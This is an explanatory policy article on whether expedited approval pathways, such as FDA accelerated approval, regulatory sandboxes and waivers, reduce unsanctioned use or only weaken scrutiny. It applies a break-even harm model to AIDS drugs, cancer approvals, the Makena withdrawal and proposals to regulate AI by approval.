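# Do expedited approval pathways for AI deployments trade safety for compliance?

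## Faster approval, unsanctioned use, and how to test the trade-off

An expedited pathway is any official route that lets a product or system be used sooner than ordinary review would. Drug regulators have used such routes for decades. Financial regulators have added regulatory sandboxes, where selected firms operate under adapted or suspended rules in supervised, time-limited trials. Governments and employers are now opening similar routes for artificial intelligence: sandboxes, provisional approvals, quick internal sign-off, and waivers. A waiver is a regulator's decision not to apply or enforce a named rule against a named party, usually on conditions.

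Supporters argue that expedited pathways can improve safety as well as speed by reducing unsanctioned use, meaning deployment or use without the approval that a law or an organisation's own policy requires. If people are going to use a system anyway, a quick route that puts them under some supervision may do more good than a thorough one that they ignore. Critics reply that most of those who take the quick route would otherwise have gone through full review, the ordinary process that the pathway shortens or replaces, so the main effect is less scrutiny. Both effects can occur in the same pathway, and the balance depends on the size of each.

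### What approval before use does

Most products can be sold without official permission. If a toaster turns out to be dangerous, the government can fine the seller or order a recall, and injured customers can sue, but only after the sale. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, describes approval regulation in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The regulator requires a firm to experiment with a new product before marketing it, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may sell it. The experiments are as essential as the veto. Many governments require a fee or a form before a business may open, but that kind of permit produces little information about the product.

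Carpenter draws two conclusions about how firms behave. First, firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than they would set for themselves. These tests account for most of the system's cost, rather than the official decision at the end. Second, firms have a reason to stay on good terms with the reviewers. A drug company makes more profit from its newest products than from its older ones, so it will soon submit another application.

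A regulator has the most power before a product's first sale. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, examines the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines and medical devices. A company cannot earn anything from a product until the FDA allows its sale. After that, the FDA can still monitor side effects and seek recalls, but the report finds that its ability to act and its record of acting successfully both drop significantly. Review before sale also puts the burden of proof on the maker. Without it, someone else has to find the faults, often an under-resourced agency or a journalist.

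The AI Now Institute credits the FDA's demands with a lasting benefit, the creation of a whole field of expertise about how drugs work. It also describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, since they can decline to prescribe or pay for a drug that the agency approved too easily. However, industry fees help fund the FDA's reviews, and the institute warns that an AI regulator built on the same lines could slide into box-ticking.

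None of this works without detection. Carpenter points out that an unlicensed barber has something to fear only because somebody enforces the licensing law. For medicines, drug-enforcement agencies do part of this work, and insurers do much of the rest by refusing to pay for products not on their lists. Even so, Carpenter notes substantial activity at the margins of the drug market, including nutritional supplements and people growing their own cannabis for their health.

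Most AI deployments need no such approval. According to the AI Now Institute, many AI systems in the United States reach the market without any standardised evaluation, and enforcement comes later, often after bad press or a whistleblower's complaint. The fines are small enough for a large company to treat as a routine expense. Medicine is the clearest exception. The FDA had approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

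Washington has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The same section gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, confirmed in July that there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Critics also question how independent the assessment can be. In *Towards Evidence-Based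 Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it. Senate negotiators have drafted a provision that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), but it has not become law.

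The trade-off can therefore arise only where a law or workplace policy requires approval, since otherwise there is no approval to speed up or evade. That includes AI that gives medical advice, drives cars or handles money, where older laws already require approval, and organisations that require staff to clear new tools. Approval regulation also fits these settings best. Carpenter doubts that a simple version would suit frontier models, because they can be adapted so easily that it is unclear what counts as one product, and because nobody can yet list everything that could go wrong, let alone assign probabilities. The AI Now Institute likewise thinks FDA-style review works best on a particular application, where a reviewer can check whether the product does a definite job safely.

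### Three ways of going faster

A regulator can shorten approval times by putting in more effort, by accepting less evidence before use, or by suspending rules. Public debate often doesn't distinguish between these methods, although they affect scrutiny very differently.

Priority review speeds up decisions on drugs through more effort. The FDA directs attention and resources to the application and aims to decide within 6 months instead of the usual 10. According to the FDA's *Priority Review*, this does not change the length of the clinical trials or the quality of evidence required.

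Accelerated approval requires less evidence before a product is approved. The agency accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as longer life. The maker must then complete a confirmatory trial to test whether the expected benefit is real. Accelerated approval is therefore a conditional approval, which lapses, or which the regulator can withdraw, if the holder does not meet stated conditions. The trial requirement is a post-deployment evidence obligation, a duty to run studies or report data after a product is in use in order to keep it in use.

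Sandboxes and waivers suspend rules. A firm might serve real customers without a licence that the law normally requires, within limits on time or numbers and with a duty to report what happens. Even if the regulator watches the firm closely, it has given up the ordinary rule's protection for the length of the trial.

Expedited pathways lower scrutiny by design only when they accept less evidence or suspend rules, so a count of "expedited" approvals is a poor measure of how often that happens. Janet Woodcock and Peter Marks made this point about drugs when they ran the FDA's two review centres for medicines. Their paper, *Delivering Promising New Medicines Without Sacrificing Safety and Efficacy*, reports that 200 of the 367 novel drugs the agency approved from 2011 through 2018 used at least one expedited programme, but only 44 came through accelerated approval. Accelerated approvals must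 meet the same statutory standard as any other, as Woodcock and Marks insist, but when the drug goes on sale the agency knows less about whether it helps patients live longer or feel better.

Extra effort can lower scrutiny in practice if staffing does not grow with the workload. Congress ties the FDA's power to collect fees from drug makers to how well it meets review deadlines. Carpenter led a study of 313 drugs that the agency approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest, as KFF Health News reports in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Research has found a similar association for expedited review in general. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a US consumer group, cites a 38% higher rate of safety label changes among drugs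 from expedited pathways between 1997 and 2014. It uses the finding to oppose an FDA pilot that promises reviews in one to two months.

These figures do not prove that haste caused the harm. Drugs still under review when the deadline arrives may be the difficult cases, and expedited programmes select drugs for serious diseases, where doctors may accept worse side effects and look for them. A label change can also be a sign that monitoring works. But the pattern is consistent enough that a promise of "same standard, more resources" deserves a check on whether the resources were provided. Any future approval gate for AI deserves the same check. One proposal would route frontier models through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such a gate would bind only as far as the centre's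 capacity allows.

### The case for and the case against

The safety case for expedited pathways requires only that quick review be better than none, even if it is worse than full review. Where detection is weak and ordinary approval is slow or costly, some people will go ahead without permission. The regulator then does not know who they are, has no data from them and cannot enforce conditions, and it may first learn of a problem when someone is injured. A faster or less expensive route gives these people more reason to apply. In return for legal status, they accept limits, report incidents and submit to an official who can stop them. The regulator also learns about activity it would otherwise not see. Carpenter similarly suggests that, through even light registration requirements for AI, a government can learn what evidence firms produce and what forms unauthorised development takes.

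The case against expedited approval is that it would mostly attract firms that would otherwise have gone through full review, not those now ignoring the rules. A firm that ignores the rules today does not fear them much, and it may see little reason to file a form that asks for its name and incident data. A firm that was preparing for full review will take the shorter route and run fewer tests, because the stricter requirements were its reason for testing. Once its product is on sale, the regulator has less leverage, so the deferred evidence may arrive late or never. Of 85 study commitments attached to drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26, or 31%, five years later, according to research that Carpenter cites. Carpenter also cites a later study that found more than seven in ten such obligations late among approvals from 2013 to 2016. On this view, the pathway improves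 compliance mostly by legalizing activity that the old rules would have stopped.

Supporters and critics of faster approval can agree on most premises, including that follow-up studies run late and that unsanctioned use exists. They disagree about how many people would switch from unsanctioned to approved use, and how much safer the switch would make them.

### A break-even test

Any deployment that uses an expedited pathway belongs to one of three groups, according to what would have happened if the pathway did not exist:

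- Drawn-in deployments would have been unsanctioned. For these the pathway adds scrutiny.
- Diverted deployments would have had full review. For these the pathway removes some.
- Added deployments would not have happened at all. For these the pathway creates whatever harm they cause, along with whatever benefit.

Suppose that each deployment causes some average amount of harm over its life, in any common unit, such as injuries or money lost. Call this amount h_full for a deployment that went through full review, h_fast for one that used the expedited pathway and h_unsanctioned for one with no approval. Normally h_full is the smallest of the three and h_unsanctioned the largest. Each drawn-in deployment then saves h_unsanctioned − h_fast. Each diverted one costs h_fast − h_full. Each added one costs the whole of h_fast, because the alternative was no deployment and no harm. So the pathway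 lowers total harm only if

drawn-in × (h_unsanctioned − h_fast) > diverted × (h_fast − h_full) + added × h_fast

In an invented example, 100 reviewed deployments cause 1 unit of harm each and 100 unsanctioned ones cause 5 each, for a total of 600. An expedited pathway then opens, and deployments that use it cause 2 units each. Fifty reviewed deployments switch to it, adding 50 units of harm, and 20 new deployments use it, adding 40. Each unsanctioned deployment that moves to the pathway reduces harm by 3 units, so it takes 30 to offset the added 90. If more than 30 move, total harm falls below 600.

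At that break-even point, 70 of the pathway's 100 users were never unsanctioned. Finding that most participants came from the ordinary queue or are new users therefore doesn't show that the pathway does damage. A long list of participants doesn't show that it helps either, since the list mixes those two groups with former unsanctioned users.

The result is much more sensitive to the quality of the fast route. If the other numbers stay fixed and only h_fast varies, the threshold moves like this:

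| Harm per fast-route deployment | Unsanctioned deployments that must move, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 (as safe as full review) | 5 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 |
| 4 | 230, which is impossible |

The last row shows what could happen if follow-up fails. Suppose the average harm of 2 assumed that a confirmatory study would expose bad products and remove them. If the study never arrives, bad products stay in use, and the average harm might be 4. Then even if all 100 unsanctioned deployments came in, total harm would be 730, well above the initial 600. The argument for conditional approval therefore depends heavily on the post-deployment evidence obligation, so the record of that obligation matters. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, a study of the new drugs of 2020, concludes that accepting less evidence typically defers the work of gathering it until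 after approval, and that the deferred evidence has not consistently informed medical practice.

The arithmetic leaves out several factors, most of which make the test harder to pass. The unsanctioned users who come forward may be the careful ones. If they would have caused harm of only 3.5 each, the threshold in the example doubles from 30 to 60. Moving reviewers to the fast route may also leave the ordinary queue short-staffed, which raises h_full for everyone still in it. Enforcement is an alternative to the pathway. If inspectors could push 30 unsanctioned deployments into full review, total harm would fall from 600 to 480, with no diverted or added deployments. A fast route looks best where such enforcement is impractical, and a claim that it is impractical also needs evidence.

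The test measures only harm, so the benefits have to be counted separately. This matters most for added deployments, which the formula counts only as harm even though some will be worth having. In a study that *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites, drugs on priority review offered a median gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one), against 0.007 for drugs on standard review. A regulator that slowed such drugs down to avoid every side effect could easily do more harm than good. The pathway deserves full credit for the benefits of added deployments, credit for the time saved on diverted ones, and little or none for the benefits of drawn-in ones, which people were already getting. For AI, benefits are often harder to estimate than harms because, as the AI Now Institute complains, clear evidence of specific benefits is lacking.

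Nobody has measured all six quantities for any real pathway. The nine cases below, from medicine and finance to AI, each show something about the three groups and about how the fast route changed harm per deployment. A fall in applications for full review may indicate diversion. Participants who had already been operating without permission are the best sign of drawn-in deployments, and late or missing follow-up studies are a warning about h_fast. Unsanctioned use is the hardest to count because the people involved have reason to hide it. Carpenter suggests treating the unauthorised activity a regulator can see as close to the minimum that exists.

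## Accelerated drug approval in the United States: how it works and what later trials found

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American AIDS patients took drugs the FDA had not approved, and did so fairly openly, whereas most unsanctioned use stays hidden. Many got them from buyers' clubs, which imported the drugs and resold them at low prices. Accelerated approval came out of the same crisis, which makes it an early test of whether a faster official route draws people away from an unofficial one.

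### AIDS and the 1992 rule

Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show that a medicine is effective as well as safe. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) describes the three phases of trials that followed from this. Phase I trials test safety in a small group for six months to a year. Phase II trials study several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and take up to two years. Phase III trials enrol thousands of patients and take another one to three years. The FDA begins its formal review only after Phase III, and many people with AIDS did not expect to live that long.

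In 1987 the FDA clarified when doctors could give experimental drugs to desperately ill patients outside trials. Activists complained that the standard for early access was still almost as high as the standard for approval. In April 1988 members of ACT UP, a New York protest group, proposed a "parallel track" that would supply experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial and had no other treatment. That autumn the FDA agreed to consider approving drugs for life-threatening diseases after Phase II trials.

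Researchers objected that patients who can get a drug outside a trial have little reason to join one that may randomly assign them to something else. This objection is serious and applies to any conditional approval. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research institute, shared the worry at first. Activists persuaded him that early access would not draw patients away from trials if it went only to people who could not take part. It might even improve the trials, because officials suspected that some participants were not following the protocol, and people who wanted only the drug could now get it elsewhere. Fauci endorsed the idea publicly in June 1989.

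A parallel track still left the drug unapproved. The next step was to approve drugs on an early sign of benefit. In 1991 the FDA approved the AIDS drug ddI because patients taking it had a small rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. It did so before the final results showed whether the rise predicted any real benefit, according to *TAG at 20*, a history by the activist organisation Treatment Action Group. In 1992 the FDA turned the practice into a general rule for serious and life-threatening diseases. That June it approved Roche's ddC (Hivid) for use with the older drug AZT, which BioWorld reported at the time as the first approval under the new process.

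### Whether the rule shrank the underground market

ddC is a useful case because patients could buy it underground before they could buy it in a pharmacy. In February 1992 between 8,000 and 10,000 AIDS patients who did not qualify for Roche's official early-access programmes had been using an unauthorised copy, according to The Pharma Letter's *US FDA BANS COPIED ZALCITABINE* (1992). A month's supply cost about $50. When the FDA tested samples, some contained no drug and others contained twice the labelled amount. Four months later the agency approved the real product, and Roche supplied every pharmacy in the country within a week, as Medtech Insight's *ROCHEs HIVID ddC ADDITIONAL DATA AT LEAST 612 MONTHS FROM REVIEW* records.

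Conditions for drawing people in were about as good as they could be, with a known group of unsanctioned users, a dangerous copy and a legal substitute. But press reports from the time give no count of patients who switched. Approval did not end the clubs either. Los Angeles Times' *Avoid Risky Products, AIDS Drugs 'Buyers' Clubs' Told* (1993) reports that the FDA wrote to 12 recognised clubs still operating in May 1993, 11 months after the approval. The clubs sold approved drugs too, for well below pharmacy prices, so approving a drug did not remove every reason to buy it there. Some customers also wanted products that no drug approval would supply. A writer in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, was taking an effective three-drug combination but still relied on the clubs for cheap supplements to treat wasting and diarrhoea.

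The FDA also supervised the clubs directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Bootleg AIDS Drug Draws FDA Warning* reported that the agency warned them about the faulty ddC but did not intend to shut them down. The clubs stopped selling the capsules when the agency asked. Its 1993 letter told them to document a doctor's involvement, avoid products from unknown manufacturers and not over-promote what they sold. This informal arrangement let the FDA reach unsanctioned users without lowering the evidence standard for any drug company, but it had gaps. In Pink Sheet's *AIDS buyers clubs*, a patient group complains that the FDA had told only the clubs it inspected about the bad ddC. The agency also worried that fraudsters would call themselves buyers' clubs to get the same tolerance.

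Accelerated approval probably led some ddC users to switch to pharmacies, since the legal drug was safer and easy to find. The size of the effect is unknown, and direct supervision of the clubs may have helped the people who stayed with them just as much.

### From surrogate to regular approval

To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The FDA must also judge the surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. After approval, doctors can prescribe the drug and insurers generally pay for it while the maker completes the confirmatory trial. The FDA then either converts the approval to a regular one or withdraws it.

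Surrogates save time because they change sooner than the outcomes patients care about. For HIV, researchers can measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for patients to fall seriously ill or die. In cancer, the usual surrogates are response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) and progression-free survival (the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies). They stand in for overall survival (how long patients live) and quality of life.

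How well a surrogate works depends on the disease. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between the common cancer surrogates and survival or quality of life as weak to moderate. The early trials are often small and have no control group, which adds to the uncertainty. Cancer drugs received more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, so most research on the pathway is about them. However, three of its most disputed approvals (Makena, Aduhelm and Elevidys) were for other conditions.

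The first drug through the process, ddC, showed that follow-up could overturn an early judgement. In 1992 the FDA's advisers supported ddC in combination with AZT and rejected it as a treatment on its own. Sixteen months later, after seeing results from a trial that compared ddC alone with ddI, they backed ddC alone and voted seven to two to recommend withdrawing the combination approval, according to Pink Sheet's *ROCHEs HIVID ddC IS EQUIVALENT TO ddI AS MONOTHERAPY* (1993). Roche kept selling ddC until the end of 2006.

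### What the cancer trials found

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) used public FDA data to find every accelerated approval of a cancer drug from 2013 to 2023. They counted indications, meaning one drug for one disease in one group of patients, because the FDA approves each use separately. They found 129 indications, covering 59 drugs. For the 46 approved between 2013 and 2017, more than five years had passed, which should be long enough for a confirmatory trial to report. The researchers counted a clinical benefit only if the trial showed longer overall survival or better quality of life.

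| Outcome for the 46 indications approved in 2013–2017 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmatory trial** | | |
| Showed a clinical benefit | 20 | 43% |
| Did not show one | 19 | 41% |
| No result yet | 7 | 15% |
| **Approval** | | |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still under accelerated approval | 7 | 15% |

Only 20 of the indications in the table had evidence that patients lived longer or better, yet the FDA converted 29 to regular approval, so it converted at least nine without such evidence.

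Some of the 19 uses behind the 41% may still help patients. A trial can miss a real benefit if it is too small or ends too soon, as the researchers acknowledge in *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research. The 43% may be too high, because a statistically reliable gain in survival can be too short to matter to a patient.

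The FDA has become quicker to withdraw drugs. Within the group of 46, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of that fall is due to limited follow-up, since a paper published in 2024 could not include a ten-year delay for a drug approved in 2017. Over the same period, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Limited follow-up would lower the later figure, so the slowdown is likely to be real.

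*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* tracks 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 61% to full approval and withdrawn 18%, and the remaining 20% were still awaiting a decision. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, so a drug had usually been sold for several years before losing approval for that use.

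### Why conversion can run ahead of proof

Much of the gap comes from what the FDA accepts as confirmation. The agency had converted 48 of the 129 indications, including some from after 2017. Liu and colleagues found that 19 of these conversions rested on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on response rate, five of which also considered how long the response lasted. The FDA converted one more after a negative confirmatory trial. So 29 conversions, or 60%, did not depend on evidence of longer survival. Naci and colleagues found a similar split in a different sample, where 26 of 51 conversions relied on surrogates. In these cases, the confirmatory evidence was either a different surrogate from the one used for accelerated approval or the same one again.

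The confirmatory trial may also study different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different use from the accelerated one. Often the drug had moved to an earlier line of therapy, meaning that patients took it before other treatments had failed. This can benefit patients and increase sales, since more people become eligible. But Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study, warns in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that it can leave important questions open, especially if the confirmatory trial fails. Doctors may then know that the drug did not help newly diagnosed patients but not whether it helps the very ill patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

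Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one ends the requirement that the company confirm the drug's benefit. Cliff points out that after conversion the FDA finds it harder to get further trials finished on time and harder to remove the drug. If the agency converts on weak evidence, it gives up its best means of getting stronger evidence. Before conversion, a company that delays its trial risks losing the approval, and Congress made that threat more credible in 2022 by giving the FDA faster withdrawal powers.

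Supporters of surrogates have a good argument in diseases where patients live for many years and take several treatments in turn. Later drugs can blur the first one's effect on survival, and a trial that waits for deaths may take a very long time. Cliff accepts this. He would insist on survival data for cancers that kill quickly, such as glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and on good quality-of-life data for slower ones. Patients who understand the evidence may also value a period in which their tumour does not grow. An oncologist quoted by HealthDay (2024) cautioned, "You can provide the data you have, but you shouldn't overpromise."

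The critics' case is therefore narrower than an objection to all surrogates. A surrogate can justify early use of a drug, and in slow diseases it may justify regular approval as well. Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one on a surrogate is much harder to justify when a survival trial was feasible, because the drug was approved early on the understanding that its maker would find out whether it helped patients.

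### What patients gained by not waiting

Counting failed drugs leaves out the people who would have died before a full review finished. Naci and colleagues tried to measure both the harms and benefits of accelerated approval for patients on Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over. For 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, they estimated how many patients used each one before the FDA converted or withdrew its approval, or until the end of 2020. They then combined these estimates with survival results from the trials to compare the patients' expected survival with what it would have been on older treatments.

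About 178,700 patients received a drug early, and together they gained an estimated 76,200 years of life, or about five months each on average. The gains were very uneven. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the total. Forty-one of the 90 indications produced no gain, and four were associated with a loss. Only ten gave patients six months or more. Just over 45% of patients took a drug for a use later shown to extend survival, and 48% took one for a use that was not.

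The estimate comes from a model whose assumptions may bias it in different directions. The model assumes no benefit from drugs without survival data, though some of them may work. It counts survival differences even where they could be due to chance. It also leaves out quality of life, so it would not count the harm if a drug made patients' last months worse. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, compared with the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts commonly treat as good value.

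In terms of the break-even test, most of these patients were using diverted deployments, which reached them sooner than full review would have allowed. But about 17% of patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew. Most of those uses would probably never have reached the market under full review, so they count as added deployments. For those patients, the pathway brought costs and side effects with no demonstrated gain. The share of patients taking drugs for later-withdrawn uses was growing, and in 2020 it was about a quarter of all patients with early access.

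According to the study, good drugs do not simply outweigh bad ones, because effective drugs tend to spend less time under accelerated approval. When a drug clearly works, the confirmatory trial tends to succeed quickly, so relatively few patients benefit from early access. When a drug does not work, the early-access period can last much longer. Breast cancer indications with a survival benefit spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, compared with 36 months for those without one. As a result, 31,200 breast cancer patients gained a total of only about 1,650 years of life. Prompt confirmatory trials would reduce the number of patients on ineffective drugs and preserve most of the benefit, which is a stronger argument for enforcing deadlines on companies than for closing the pathway.

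### Deadlines for the reviewers

Congress set deadlines for FDA reviews in 1992, the year of the accelerated approval rule. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) follows up Carpenter's earlier finding that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. It first shows that the deadlines clearly changed the agency's behaviour. Once the six-month limit for priority drugs was in force, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

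The researchers then followed 337 drugs submitted under the new system. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, although withdrawals are rare and that figure probably rests on a few cases. The comparison accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and whether it had priority status. The researchers suspect that the problems arise at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, the FDA may be right to approve a drug but, in its hurry, approve it with the wrong instructions.

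The result is disputed. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reran the analysis after correcting what they describe as clear errors in the data and adding other factors that could explain the pattern. The link they found was "neither robust nor statistically significant". FDA officials had also contested the earlier version of the study. There is good evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines, but it is uncertain whether this causes harm.

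### Speed from extra attention

The Breakthrough Therapy Designation, which began in 2012, is a better test of whether regulators can save time without giving up safety. If early results suggest that a drug is much better than existing ones, senior FDA officials advise the company on trial design. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) studied 396 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2018, including 60 with the breakthrough therapy designation. Comparing drugs with and without the designation directly would have been misleading, because the FDA gives it to unusually promising drugs for serious diseases. The researchers therefore matched the designated drugs to earlier ones that would probably have qualified if the programme had existed, matched the other drugs to similar earlier ones, and compared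 how the two groups had changed over time.

Designated drugs spent 23% less time in late-stage development. By one calculation, this cut about a year from the period between the start of Phase III and the application for approval. The FDA's review time did not change, as one would expect if the saving came from advice on trials. Inexperienced companies gained the most in the final phase. The researchers found no detectable increase in side-effect reports per patient during the first two to six months on the market, and could rule out a rise of more than about 20%. Chandra and colleagues reached the same conclusions in the journal version, published in February 2026.

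The designation did change the evidence, however. Phase III trials of designated drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Both features protect a trial against bias. Chandra and colleagues reasonably argue that for some deadly diseases a simpler trial is more ethical and easier to fill, and that a large effect can be obvious without a control group. But six months of side-effect reports cannot show whether a drug works, so the study supports a claim about short-term safety and leaves open whether doctors know less about the benefits. It also makes extra effort harder to separate from weaker evidence, since official advice helped companies choose the simpler trials.

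The two routes often overlap. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 63% of the converted cancer approvals that could have received the designation had it. A drug can thus reach the market on a surrogate endpoint from a small trial that FDA officials helped design, before a confirmatory trial has tested its clinical benefit.

Congress gave the FDA no additional money for the breakthrough programme. Chandra and colleagues note that the senior officials had to take time from other work, possibly including oversight of the studies that companies must do after approval. If so, the agency sped up new drugs partly by doing less to check those it had already approved.

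## When follow-up fails: Makena, Aduhelm, Elevidys and the 2022 reform

By the time a confirmatory trial fails, patients are taking the drug, doctors are used to prescribing it and a company is earning money from it. Makena, Aduhelm and Elevidys show how effective the FDA's power to withdraw an accelerated approval is in those conditions. Of the three, the FDA formally used that power only against Makena, and removal came four years after the confirmatory trial failed.

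### How Makena reached the market

Makena is a weekly hormone injection, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, for pregnant women who have previously given birth too early. FDA's drug centre (CDER) reports in *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) that in a trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. But preventing early birth is meant to protect the baby, and the researchers had not designed the trial to test whether the drug did that.

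In 2006, the FDA's outside advisers on Makena voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for newborn health. According to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, an FDA statistician who had found the existing evidence too weak eventually supported approval because a confirmatory trial would address most of the remaining concerns. The FDA approved Makena on 3 February 2011, after three rounds of review.

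Makena's approval may have moved some patients to a drug whose quality the FDA had reviewed. KFF Health News' *Call For FDA To Withdraw Preterm Birth Drug Divides Doctors and Insurers* reports that many obstetricians had prescribed some form of the drug since about 2003. Before 2011, the FDA had approved no product for preventing preterm birth. Pharmacies may make, or "compound", such drugs under certain conditions, but the FDA does not check compounded drugs before sale.

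Makena's confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women and took nearly a decade. American women had little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, so the company recruited mostly abroad. AIDS researchers had warned in the 1980s that early access would discourage people from joining trials, and in this case the approval did slow the trial it depended on.

The company announced the results on 8 March 2019. Among babies whose mothers took Makena, 5.4% died or had one of several serious complications, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group. The drug also did not reduce early births, the effect that had justified its approval. The trial paper, *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestation*, reported no increase in deaths of fetuses or young infants.

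### Four years from failed trial to removal

The dates below come from FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023), except for the first, which is the company's announcement.

| Stage | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA staff review the results and propose withdrawal | 8 March 2019 | 5 October 2020 | 19 |
| FDA decides whether to grant the company a hearing | 5 October 2020 | 18 August 2021 | 10 |
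| Both sides prepare for the hearing | 18 August 2021 | 17 October 2022 | 14 |
| Hearing, report, replies and final decision | 17 October 2022 | 6 April 2023 | 6 |

The first stage was the longest, and the company had little control over it. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns. Thirteen of the 16 also found no substantial evidence that the drug prevented early birth. Yet the vote for withdrawal was only 9 to 7, so at least four of those 13 did not vote to remove the drug. The FDA took another 11 months to propose withdrawal.

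The company then asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, and received extra time to submit its evidence. The agency took more than eight months after that to grant the hearing. Janet Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, had stepped aside because of her earlier involvement, and the chief scientist decided in her place.

Over the following year, according to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023), the two sides disputed which documents each should hand over. Meanwhile the presiding officer, Celia Witten, worked out the questions for the advisers and the rules for submissions, and consulted both sides and professional societies about the expertise the panel needed. The hearing lasted three days. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale while the company ran another trial.

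In March 2023 Covis, which had bought the company that sold Makena, agreed to withdraw the drug. According to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*, Covis asked for 21 weeks to wind down so that women could finish their treatment and existing stocks could run out. The FDA refused and ended the approval on 6 April, 12 years after granting it.

The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) counts at least 66,000 patients on Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes, who took the drug between 2019 and 2021, during the dispute. Medicaid spent about $362 million on it in those years. Covis reported that use had fallen by 45%, so some doctors responded to the failed trial without waiting for the FDA. Others kept prescribing the drug, which can cause blood clots and had no demonstrated benefit.

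### Why withdrawal is slow

Doubt about a drug's benefit keeps it off the market before approval but can help keep it on sale afterwards. The FDA's drug centre stated that it would have refused Makena approval by any route if it had seen both trials together in 2011. To remove the drug on the same evidence, the centre had to give formal notice, prove its grounds and answer each new analysis from the company.

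Covis conceded that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that Makena might work for women at higher risk. It pointed to a subgroup of 87 of the 1,708 participants, in an analysis it described as "hypothesis generating", and proposed to sell the drug only to higher-risk women while it ran a new trial. The FDA expected another trial to take at least ten years. One adviser, Dr Ellenberg, noted that even two clearly negative trials could not prove that a drug has no effect. The law did not require such proof to withdraw a drug, only that the evidence no longer showed it to be effective. Still, the company could always suggest another group of patients whom the drug might help.

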